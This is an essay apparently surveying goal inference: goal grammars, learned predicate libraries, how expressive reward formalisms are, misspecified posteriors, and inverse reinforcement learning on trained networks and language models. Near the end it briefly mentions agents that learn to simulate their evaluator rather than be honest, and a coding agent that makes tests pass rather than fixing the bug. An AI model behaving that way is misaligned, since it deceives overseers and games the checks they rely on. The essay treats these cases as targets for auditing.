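*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* describes a library that does extend what its goal language can express. It works with three physics simulators, one of which is a game of pool. A person or a language model supplies labels for events, such as "cushion rebound". For each label, an evolutionary search writes a small program, called a detector, that reads the raw positions of the objects and marks the steps at which the event happens. A detector's score is

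$$\rho+\eta-\lambda-\psi.$$

Here $\rho$ measures whether recordings with similar movements receive similar marks, and $\eta$ measures how much the detector differs from those already in the library. The term $\lambda$ penalizes long programs, and $\psi$ penalizes slow ones. The search adds the detector to the library if its score passes a threshold. The final library has 12 patterns for each simulator.

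A language model then translates instructions into reward programs that combine these patterns with "and", "or", "not", "after" and a count. The programs can also check whether an object ends up near a given point. For pool, the researchers used ten instructions and 100 table layouts and searched for shots that scored well. Shots chosen with these programs succeeded more often than shots chosen with a reward given only for complete success, because the programs also gave partial credit.

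The detectors are predicates in the language of the reward programs. Without a detector for cushion rebounds, that language couldn't express "without touching a cushion". But in Python, a detector is just a named piece of code. Whether an addition is a fragment or a predicate therefore depends on the language it is added to.

The translated goals did not always match the instructions. One instruction was to pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion, but the published program also requires the cue ball to curve around the black ball and finish near a particular spot.

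The system starts from instructions rather than an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't test goal inference. Its way of choosing detectors might also miss what an agent cares about. The measure $\rho$ compares recordings by the objects' positions, so it gives no direct credit for detecting a change of colour, even if the agent's goal depends on colour. The researchers also learned a separate library for each simulator and did not test transfer between them. An observer with a new kind of environment would have to learn a new library.

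### The cost to unfamiliar goals

A library shortens the goals that resemble earlier ones, which makes every other goal relatively longer. Suppose a sixth agent follows a stricter version of the drying rule, "always ((not *water*) or ((not *recharge*) until *dry*))", which requires an agent that touches water to visit a drying tile even if it never recharges. The expression has size eight and contains neither *safe* nor *errand*. A search in order of size tries 287,236 smaller expressions first in the original language, and 935,898 after the two new names are added.

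The prior changes far more than the search does. With the earlier rule probabilities, each operator has probability 0.06 and the predicates share 0.64. In the original language, the sixth agent's goal is about 1,700 times as probable as the fifth agent's. If we add the two names to the predicates and all six share the 0.64 equally, the fifth agent's goal becomes about 720,000 times as probable as the sixth agent's. The observer would then need very strong evidence from the sixth agent before considering its actual goal as likely as "*safe* and *errand*".

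This shift is justified if new agents resemble the old ones. A robot that has avoided water in four jobs may well avoid it in the fifth. But the compression objective measures only how well a library fits the goals already found. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies the harder problem of choosing fragments while future tasks are uncertain, and compares people's choices with those of computer models.

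LILO reduces part of the risk by rebuilding its library from the original language in every round, so a poor fragment from an early round can disappear later. Rebuilding doesn't help if all the solved goals are of the same kind. The problem can reinforce itself, because a search that tries familiar goals first will mostly find familiar goals, which then determine the next library.

An observer can avoid much of the harm by using the library to decide which goals to try first, but not to judge how probable they are. After finding a goal, the observer expands the library names in it and computes the prior in the original language, which restores the sixth agent's advantage of 1,700 to 1. The observer can also alternate between the two languages, one expression at a time. Finding a goal then takes at most twice as many attempts as in the original language, and goals built from familiar fragments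 still turn up early.

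## What a goal language cannot express or a search cannot reach

A library helps an observer find long goals, but the agent's real goal may still be missing from the candidates that the observer ends up comparing. The toy grammar for the keys-and-chests maze shows three ways this can happen:

- The language can't express the goal. No expression in the toy grammar means "open an even number of chests". More data and more computing time don't help, so the observer has to change the language.
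- The search doesn't reach the goal. "Collect every key, and only then open chests" has size seven, so an observer who stops after the 35,920 expressions of up to size six never scores it. More computing time would fix this.
- The prior makes the goal negligible. With the original rule probabilities, "eventually *nochests*" is about 181,000 times as probable as "collect every key, and only then open chests". Suppose each episode doubles the odds in favour of the longer goal. After ten episodes the shorter goal is still 177 times as probable, and the longer one takes the lead only after the eighteenth. More data would fix this, provided the two goals predict different behaviour.

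In all three cases the observer sees the same thing, which is a posterior that favours some other goal.

### Where each language stops

Each goal in this table is beyond one language but within reach of another:

| Goal | Can't express it | Can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Use one left door and one right door, in either order | Rewards for single steps | Temporal logic |
| Open an even number of chests, however many there are | Temporal logic | Reward machine |
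| Pull the red lever as often as the blue one | Reward machine | Reward program |
| Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more | Reward program that scores one episode at a time | Function of the success rate |

A reward that depends only on the current step is called a Markov reward. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a left door and a right door that both lead onwards. The state records only which room the agent is in. If $V(LR)$ is the agent's return for going left and then right, then any Markov reward gives

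$$V(LR)+V(RL)=V(LL)+V(RR),$$

because each side contains the reward for every door exactly once. The two acceptable routes, $LR$ and $RL$, therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use a task with this structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* to prove that some sets of acceptable policies have no Markov reward. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with policies that differ from it in one action, and uses linear programming to look for rewards that rank the acceptable ones higher. They tested random sets of policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The problem therefore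 extends beyond contrived cases, although random sets of policies may not resemble the goals of real agents.

Adding memory to the state can remove the difficulty. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple way of constructing states resolves the counterexample. In the two rooms, a flag recording whether the agent has used a left door would be enough.

An observer might never notice that the flag was missing. If the agent always goes left and then right, a reward of 1 for each of those choices fully explains its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any agent that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a Markov reward that fits its behaviour. The error appears if somebody locks the first left door. The agent then goes right and then left, but the inferred reward predicts right and then right.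 Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them.

### Counting

A reward machine needs only two nodes, "even" and "odd", to express the goal of leaving after opening an even number of chests. Opening a chest moves the machine to the other node, and leaving earns a reward of 1 from "even" and 0 from "odd".

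No temporal logic formula can do this for every number of chests, even with the extra operator "next". Suppose the agent opens chests on $k$ consecutive steps and then leaves, and its other labels stay the same throughout the run. A formula with $n$ "next" operators has the same value at the start of the run for every $k$ above $n$. The proof builds the formula up from its parts:

- A predicate depends only on the current step, and "not", "and" and "or" only combine values that already agree.
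- "Next" moves one step along, so it shortens the run by one but also leaves one fewer "next" in the formula.
- For "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", compare runs of length $k$ and $k+1$. At the start, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ have the same values in both. If $\psi$ is true, the whole expression is true in both runs, and if neither is true, it is false in both. If only $\varphi$ is true, the value for the longer run is whatever it is one step later, when a run of length $k$ remains.

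"Eventually" and "always" can be defined from "until" and "not", so they add no expressive power. Runs of $n+1$ and $n+2$ chests therefore get the same value, even though only one of those numbers is odd. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the general result that, among conditions a finite machine can check, temporal logic expresses exactly the counter-free ones, which never require a machine to cycle through its nodes as the same input repeats.

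Designers can extend the logic. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) describes a version that includes regular expressions and can express everything a finite automaton can on finite trajectories. In the logics of *Temporal Logics with Language Parameters* (2019), designers can attach an automaton to "until", for example to require something on every other step.

A finite machine is limited too, because it cannot compare two counts that have no upper bound. Suppose the goal is to pull a red lever some number of times, pull a blue lever equally often and then leave. There are $m+1$ possible counts from 0 to $m$, so a machine with $m$ nodes must be in the same node after $i$ red pulls as after $j$, for some two different counts $i$ and $j$. If $i$ blue pulls follow, the machine gives the same reward in both cases, although the counts match only in the first. A program can check this goal with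 two counters and a comparison. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) adds counts to temporal logic for the same purpose, so that the formula $\#a-\#b=0$ means that $a$ and $b$ have occurred equally often.

These proofs hold only when the numbers involved can grow without limit. In a maze with ten chests, a temporal formula can list the cases 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If the episode has a maximum length, a machine with enough nodes can compare the two levers. The goal can then be expressed, but the expression is long, so the observer is more likely to miss it because the search doesn't reach it or the prior gives it too little probability.

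### Languages that each reach something different

Goal languages can't all be ranked from least to most expressive. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it proves whether one can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Temporal logic and reward machines each produce rankings that the other can't.

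In a deterministic environment, a reward machine can rank three policies as good, better and best, whereas a temporal logic formula can only separate those that satisfy it from those that don't. But when an agent runs forever, a formula can distinguish zero risk from a tiny risk more sharply than a reward machine can. Suppose the agent has a constant chance $\epsilon$ of touching lava at each step. The probability of satisfying "always not *lava*" is 1 if $\epsilon$ is zero and 0 if it is any larger, because the agent eventually touches lava. A reward machine discounts later rewards, so a tiny $\epsilon$ makes only a tiny difference to the return. The formula loses this advantage in episodes of fixed length. With $\epsilon=0.0001$ and 100 steps, the agent still satisfies the formula 99% of the time.

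Subramani and colleagues considered only policies that depend on the current state. They note that their hierarchy of formalisms changes when agents have memory. Reward machines can then distinguish some policies that a formalism near the top of the original hierarchy can't.

### Averages, risk and possibility

A Markov reward cannot express some goals that involve several quantities. Suppose a robot can follow one of three policies, which deliver on average 10 coffees and no letters, no coffees and 10 letters, or 4 of each. If the goal is to make the smaller of the two averages as large as possible, the third policy is best. But a weighted sum with positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ never ranks it first, because it gives that policy $4(w_1+w_2)$ and the better of the other two at least $5(w_1+w_2)$. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards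 only if some weighted sum of those rewards also does. Their result also rules out strict priorities, such as "coffee first, and letters only to break ties", except in degenerate cases.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5 points, but a cautious agent might value the square root of its total, which gives 2.24 for the safe option and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. No Markov reward can produce this square root across all trajectories, because if two Markov rewards rank every trajectory alike and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

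A reward program can't express every goal about averages across episodes, even if it can take the square root of an episode's total or return the smaller of two totals. For example, a robot that delivers 10 coffees on half its days and 10 letters on the others averages 5 of each, but a program that scores each day by the smaller total returns zero every day.

The goal "succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more" cannot be expressed for the same reason. If a program gives $x$ for success and $y$ for failure, a policy that succeeds half the time averages $(x+y)/2$. This equals the score of a policy that always succeeds only if $x = y$, but then a policy that always fails gets the same score too.

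A program that reads only what happened also can't evaluate goals about what could have happened. Skalse and Abate call these goals modal, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Someone who knows a particular maze can list the squares with a route back to the start and write an ordinary reward from that list, but the list would be wrong in a different maze. A program that also receives the rules of the environment could compute the list.

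A more expressive goal language makes inverse planning harder, because the observer needs a planner that can plan for each candidate goal. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms for some multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their comparison are intractable to optimise in general.

### A universal language with a simplicity prior

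An observer could try to avoid choosing a grammar by allowing every program that computes a reward. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, suggest this under the name universal inverse reinforcement learning. Each reward function $u$ gets the prior weight

$$w_u=2^{-\ell(u)},$$

where $\ell(u)$ is the length of its program in bits. Every computable reward then has a prior above zero, and each extra bit halves it. The language can now express the even number of chests and the matching lever pulls. But it also readmits "do exactly what this policy does", which a small grammar conveniently excludes, and it can still use only the information it receives.

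The prior depends on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. Let $K_A(u)$ be the length of the shortest program for $u$ in language $A$. For any two universal languages $A$ and $B$,

$$K_A(u)\le K_B(u)+c_{AB}.$$

This holds because the shortest program for $u$ in $B$ becomes a program for $u$ in $A$ when we put an interpreter for $B$, written in $A$, in front of it. The constant $c_{AB}$ is the length of the interpreter, so it is the same for every goal.

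Adding a constant to a goal's description length multiplies its prior probability by a constant factor. An interpreter of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, can change a goal's prior weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. If one goal's weight changes this much and its rival's does not, the observer needs 100 episodes that each double the odds to undo the effect. If the two goals predict the same behaviour in every available environment, no amount of data will undo it.

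Orseau and colleagues describe a strong guarantee for the corresponding prior over devices, which map inputs directly to outputs without using a goal. If a computable rule describes a system's behaviour, the weighted average of all devices soon predicts almost as well as that rule. This guarantee covers predictions in the situations the observer sees, but it doesn't mean the observer has found the goal behind the behaviour.

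Nobody can compute this prior exactly. To find the shortest program for a goal, the observer would have to run all the shorter ones, but some never finish and there is no general way to tell which. A practical search therefore has to limit program length and running time. If programs are strings of bits, a search of a million programs covers only those up to about 19 bits long, or little more than two characters. The 100-bit interpreter alone is far longer than that. The choice of language determines which goals have programs short enough to find, so it again determines which goals the observer considers.

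Orseau and colleagues discuss the speed prior, a computable alternative that also penalises programs for running time. They note that it greatly weakens the invariance theorem, which makes the choice of language matter more. In their method, the speed prior would penalise devices for the time spent planning but not agent descriptions, so almost anything could look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a manual adjustment that makes goals less probable, for example by doubling the penalty for length so that a goal's weight becomes $2^{-2\ell(u)}$.

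In the experiments by Orseau and colleagues, the observer considered only four goals, each to reach a balloon of a particular colour, rather than using a universal prior over goals. One object moved along the walls of a gridworld, and the negative log probability of its path was 46 under the four goals and 20 under the devices. Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple reactive rule describes the object well, though they admit that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. Their comparison couldn't test that explanation because "avoid walls" wasn't among the four goals.

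### Confidence without the right answer

The posterior over a set of goals adds up to 1 even when the agent's goal is missing, so it has to concentrate somewhere or keep moving. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, it ends up confined to a particular set of candidates. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give conditions under which it concentrates on the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If the real probabilities are $p$ and a candidate predicts $q$, this divergence is

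$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It measures how much log probability the candidate loses per observation compared with the true probabilities.

Suppose a maze agent always heads for a gem. At every junction, one path leads to a key and the other to a chest. The gem is randomly placed on the key's side 70% of the time, so the agent takes the key's path 70% of the time. An observer considers two goals with equal priors. "Collect keys" predicts the key's path with probability 0.9, and "open chests" predicts it with probability 0.1. Their divergences from the agent's real behaviour are 0.15 and 1.03, so "collect keys" is closer.

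Each turn towards a key multiplies the odds in favour of "collect keys" by 9, and each turn towards a chest divides them by 9. These are the results if exactly 70% of the turns are towards keys:

| Junctions | Turns towards a key | Odds for "collect keys" over "open chests" | Chance of so few such turns if "collect keys" were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 6,561 to 1 | 7% |
| 20 | 14 | 43 million to 1 | 1.1% |
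| 100 | 70 | about $10^{38}$ to 1 | less than 1 in 4 million |

The observer becomes more certain of "collect keys" even as the evidence against it grows. The odds overwhelmingly favor that goal, but the observer can tell that something is missing by comparing the predicted 90% with the observed 70%. Adding "fetch the gem", which predicts the agent's actual turn with probability 0.9 each time, would make that goal 729 times as probable as "collect keys" after ten junctions.

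Two wrong goals can also be equally close to the truth. If the gem lay on the key's side half the time, neither candidate would have a lasting advantage, but one would usually be ahead by chance. After 100 junctions, the difference between the two kinds of turn would typically be about 10, which gives odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 for the leading goal. The observer would be nearly certain most of the time, but the favoured goal would occasionally change. Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never settles.

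In one of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the observer needed a hypothesis that allowed for a change of goal. An object headed for a magenta balloon, then turned away and went to a green one. Its path had a negative log probability of 92 if the object was an agent with a single goal and 64 if it was a device, so the observer would have classed it as a device. When the hypotheses included agents that can change goals, the figure for an agent fell to 30, and the same path became strong evidence of an agent.

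Raising the likelihood to a power below one, as Topper and colleagues do for reward machines, would make the observer's confidence grow more slowly, but with enough data the observer would still settle on the same wrong goal. Bervoets, Faure and Renou identify a way that departing from Bayes' rule may help a learner whose candidates may all be wrong, but no updating rule can select a goal that isn't among the candidates.

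The closest wrong goal also depends on which situations the observer chooses. In mazes where the gem always lies beside the key, "collect keys" predicts well and passes the check. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews learning with an incorrect model when the learner's own actions affect the data. An observer who chooses each new maze to study the leading candidate goal is in that position, and may never create the maze that would refute it.

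### How much coverage a grammar provides

A grammar is useful because it makes the search systematic. An observer who has scored every expression up to size six can say that none of them explains the behaviour better than the current favourite. A handwritten list doesn't support such a claim, because its author may have overlooked a simple combination. Other people can also inspect the grammar and name a goal that it can't express. The grammar also produces combinations that nobody listed, as happened in Davidson and colleagues' search for new games.

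The argument against goal grammars is that they only recombine the concepts their designer gave them. All 149 million expressions of size ten in the toy grammar are built from the same four predicates, and none refers to a gem. A large number of candidates may reassure the observer, but it does not make the missing concept any more likely to appear. The many rare structures in Davidson and colleagues' games suggest that gaps are likely even when the goals come from people.

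A grammar covers combinations of its concepts well but does not cover concepts it lacks, so a claim of coverage is meaningful only together with the vocabulary, the operators and the maximum size. For example, "No goal of up to size six over these four predicates fits better" is informative, whereas a bare count such as "We searched 35,920 goals" is not, particularly when many of those goals are duplicates.

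Language models could supply some of the missing concepts. A model that writes reward code can refer to gems even if the designer never added a predicate for them, provided the state it receives records them. But its proposals reflect what people have written about goals, and a trained network's goal may be something that no person would want or describe. The model has also learned many of the same concepts as the designer, so if the designer has missed a goal, the model's failure to propose it adds little evidence that the goal is unlikely.

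Sampling from a model also lacks the guarantee that enumeration provides. Suppose the model writes the agent's real goal once in 10,000 independent attempts on average. After 1,000 attempts, the observer has a 9.5% chance of having seen it, and needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The observer doesn't know the true rate, so failing to find a better goal after 1,000 attempts is only weak evidence that none exists.

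It is more efficient to use the model to generate predicates and the grammar to combine them. If the model generates "looks like a key" even once, and the observer can build a reliable detector for it, the toy grammar gains 26,950 expressions of up to size six that contain this predicate, without the model having to generate any of them.

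## Applying the method to trained networks

In most of the tests so far, researchers gave a goal to a planner, a scripted expert or a person, and then compared the inferred goal with the original. With a trained network, they know which reward they used in training, but the network's goal may be different, as the keys-and-chests agent showed. They can therefore judge a candidate goal only by how well it predicts behaviour, preferably in situations that weren't used to choose it.

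### What the observer can still assume

The assumptions behind inverse planning hold up better for a reinforcement-learning agent in a simulator than for a language-model agent that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor:

| Assumption | Agent in a simulator | Language model using tools |
|---|---|---|
| The observer knows what each action does | Yes, by running the simulator | Only in a closed test environment |
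| The agent acts nearly optimally | Often in familiar levels, less often in new ones | Depends on the difficulty of the task |
| The observer knows which predicates are true | The simulator's records help, but the agent may see only pixels | Many predicates need a judgment about text, such as "the reply is honest" |
| The goal stays the same | The network stays the same once training ends | The goal changes with the prompt |
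| There is enough varied behaviour | New levels are cheap | Runs are slower and cost more |

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model acts optimally. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, read a text map of a maze and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids but 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids, so mistakes were about eight times as common on the large grids. An observer who assumed the small-grid error rate for every grid would treat mistakes on the large grids as much stronger evidence against the true goal than they are.

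Some of the network's mistakes may come from an incorrect internal map of the maze. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct that map. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. This is only suggestive, because about half of all possible moves in an open grid lead towards the goal, so a random move would often count as optimal. Altering single layers at the positions where the probe read the activity also did not change the network's moves.

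*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives another way to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of interest. It estimates a model's abilities from subtasks, then measures how fully the model uses them on the whole task. An observer could use these estimates to set the planner's error rate, but the method assumes the goal is already known.

The prompt doesn't fully determine a language model's goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in a maze with no door, GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A grammar containing only "reach the goal square" would treat the non-optimal moves towards the key as errors, although they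 have an obvious pattern.

### Predicting the choices of trained maze agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come close to structured goal inference on agents with unknown goals. They trained neural networks to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained some of them in a second stage with a different target. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

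Each object received a score for each agent, and the difference between two objects' scores predicted how often the agent would choose one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, averaged over 108 agents. The agents generally responded more to shape than to colour, and features of the first target still attracted them after the second stage.

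Brown and Young also model how these preferences arise. Let $\phi$ list an object's features, and let the matrix $S$ describe how readily the network learns to value each one. If training starts from zero and brings the target $\phi_g$ to a value of 1, another object $\phi'$ gets the value

$$\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^\top\phi_g}{\lVert S^\top\phi_g\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose shape has a weight of 2 in $S$, colour has a weight of 1, and the features don't affect each other. After training on a red cross, "cross" is worth 0.8 and "red" 0.2, so a black cross is worth 0.8. A second stage of training, on black crosses, needs to add only 0.2 to bring their value to 1. It raises "cross" to 0.96 and "black" to 0.04, and leaves "red" at 0.2. The red cross is now worth 1.16, so the agent prefers it to the black cross it was last trained to find.

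Brown and Young saw the same kinds of effect in their agents. Early values persisted, and a shared feature stopped the network from learning to value a new feature. However, a version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the preferences. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. An observer could use such a model as a prior based on how networks learn rather than on the games people invent.

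But this family of goals is much narrower than a grammar. It can express "crosses are worth more than rings" but not "visit a cross, then a ring". The same scores would fit a network that simply turned towards crosses. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once, so the results may not carry over to other systems.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

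The published tests on language models again use goals that the researchers chose. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. Each candidate reward had the form $w\cdot h(o)+b$, where $h(o)$ is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the text $o$. They adjusted $w$ and $b$ so that non-toxic outputs from the trained model scored higher than toxic outputs from the original.

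The inferred rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Both were more accurate than the reward used in training. A perfect copy of that reward would have had the same accuracy as the original, so these figures show that the method learned to detect toxicity, not that it recovered the reward exactly. Eight versions of the reward for the smaller model did similarly well, although some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text.

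Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the inferred rewards. For the 410-million-parameter model, the probability of toxic output was 23.65% before training, 22.16% after training on the original reward and 22.29% after training on the inferred one. The similar results are weak evidence that the inferred reward works like the original, because the original had so little effect. The smaller model provides a better test because its probability of toxic output fell further, from 12.38% to 6.71% with the original reward and to 6.15% with the inferred one.

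Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, inferred a probability distribution over linear rewards instead of a single one, for models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they compared a reply $o^+$ from the trained model with a reply $o^-$ from the original. The likelihood of this pair under weights $\theta$ was

$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta\cdot[\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

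where $\phi$ lists features of a reply and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. They split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The posterior narrowed with every round. New models trained on the average reward from the first round produced incoherent fragments that avoided toxic words. Models trained on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as models trained on the real reward. The new models' behaviour is better evidence than the narrowing, because a posterior can also narrow around a wrong goal.

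Bou and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the reward rose with a text's distance from the training data (a correlation of 0.989). This largely follows from their use of a linear reward. The variance of $\theta\cdot\phi(o)$ is $\sum_i\sigma_i^2\phi_i(o)^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of weight $i$, so it grows as the features move away from their average of zero. An observer can use this uncertainty to detect unfamiliar text, but not to detect a wrong goal that fits familiar text.

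This likelihood also treats every consistent difference between the two models as part of the goal. If training happened to make replies shorter, the inferred reward would favour short replies. The likelihood treats a prompt and its reply as a single step, so there is no environment to plan in. This avoids the hardest assumption for a model using tools, but it leaves out plans that take several steps.

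No one appears to have published a test of a goal grammar on a frontier language model, though little-known or unpublished tests may exist. Such a test would need candidate objectives that training could have failed to distinguish. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. For a coding agent, "fix the bug" and "make the tests pass" are a similar pair. A project with a faulty test that correct code fails would distinguish them.

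### Heuristics without a compact goal

A trained network may follow many context-dependent rules, such as "turn towards yellow shapes" and "leave dead ends", which together earned a high reward in training, and have no goal short enough to write down. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that networks don't encode goals directly. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks each learned one of two tasks, and a classifier given their raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which. This result is weak evidence against inferring goals from behaviour, since networks with very different weights can make the same choices.

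A goal can describe a network well even if the network doesn't represent that goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network only reacts to the current position. A full description of it is mostly a long list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of how well a goal predicts an agent's actions, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the MEG of a policy $\pi$ for a reward $R$ is

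$$\mathrm{MEG}_R(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is a noisy planner for $R$, much like the Boltzmann-rational agent, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. MEG therefore measures how much better the best-fitting planner predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does, in log probability. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the average log probability is −0.50 for the planner and −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, as does one that always goes away from it, because $\beta$ can be negative.

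When the goal is unknown, the observer takes the highest MEG over a family of rewards. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this version and the one for a known goal in a gridworld with a cliff. Known-goal MEG fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell for an optimal agent when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of a goal. But the maximum over the family stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower reward explained this well.

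A low MEG for every candidate would support the heuristics hypothesis, but it could also mean that the family lacks the right goal. A high MEG doesn't rule out heuristics, because MEG compares the agent with random guessing, not with other rules. The rule "go towards the smell of cheese" would also score 0.69. The score also depends on the choice of variables. Any deterministic agent gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. When an agent receives an instruction, they recommend including it among the variables.

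To test heuristics properly, the observer has to enter them as a competitor. Orseau and colleagues do this with their goal-free devices, whose context is the previous move and what is in front of the agent. With four possible moves, the probability of action $a$ in context $c$, averaged over all such devices, is

$$\frac{T_{c,a}+1}{T_c+4},$$

where $T_c$ counts earlier visits to the context and $T_{c,a}$ counts how often the agent chose $a$ there. In a new context, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the agent then makes the same move five times, the probability of that move rises to 6/9. The device model therefore has to learn every rule from data, whereas a goal can predict the right move in a context that the agent has never met.

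In one example, an object took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away. The negative log probability was 84 for the devices and 72 for the goals, so a goal was the better explanation despite the detour. For 100 random moves, the values were 142 for the devices and 144 for the goals, which gave the devices a posterior of 92%. But guessing at random among four moves gives $100\ln 4\approx 139$, which is lower than both, so the observer should include random guessing as a third possible explanation.

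For a trained network, the contexts would have to include more of the network's input, such as the nearest object and its colour. To keep the comparison fair, the observer could fit the goals and the device model to the same mazes and score both on new ones.

### A test for the keys-and-chests agent

According to Arghal and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly. A trained network won't meet these conditions exactly, but well-chosen mazes can still narrow the list of candidate goals.

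The observer extends the toy grammar with "can be picked up" and with points for each key, generates candidates, and keeps those that fit existing recordings. Suppose four goals remain, and the observer adds the competing rule "go to the nearest key". The table shows which corridor each goal or rule predicts the agent will enter in five invented mazes. In mazes A, B, C and E, a door closes behind the agent, so it can enter only one corridor. The agent starts with one key in mazes A and D.

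| Maze | Left corridor | Right corridor | Open chests | Collect keys | Collect anything | Collect every key before opening a chest | Go to the nearest key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A key | A chest | Right | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| B | A key | Two gems | Either | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| C | One key, close by | Three keys, further away | Either | Right | Right | Either | Left |
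| D | The last key, behind a chest | A longer way to the same key, with no chest | Left | Left | Left | Right | Left |
| E | A key, then a chest | Nothing | Left | Left | Left | Left | Left |

The observer also needs mirror images of these mazes, because an agent that always turned left would match the last column perfectly.

To decide which maze to run next, the observer can calculate how much one run is expected to reveal. If $p_g$ is the probability that an agent with goal $g$ goes left, and $H$ is the entropy of the choice in bits, the expected information is

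$$H\Big(\sum_g P(g)\,p_g\Big)-\sum_g P(g)\,H(p_g).$$

Suppose the five hypotheses start with equal probabilities, and each assigns probability 0.9 to its preferred corridor. A run then yields on average 0.36 bits of information in A or D, 0.35 in B and 0.30 in C. It yields none in E, because every hypothesis makes the same prediction there.

If the agent goes left in eight out of ten runs of maze C, the odds of "go to the nearest key" over "collect keys" rise by a factor of $9^6$, or about 531,000. The observer should then add a version of "collect keys" in which one key now is worth more than three keys later, because this version also predicts going left.

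Results from maze E can't show which hypothesis is best, but they can count against all of them. If the agent had a 90% chance of going left, as every hypothesis predicts, the chance of it going left in ten or fewer of 20 runs would be about 7 in a million. Reliably going right in both A and D would also contradict every hypothesis. Before rejecting them all, the observer should check that the agent can still navigate these mazes, since an agent that reaches nothing may be unable to find its way.

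A candidate objective that passes these tests still has to predict the agent's behaviour in new mazes better than the device model does. If the best candidate changes with details such as wall colour or starting square, and the device model predicts those changes, the heuristics hypothesis becomes more likely.
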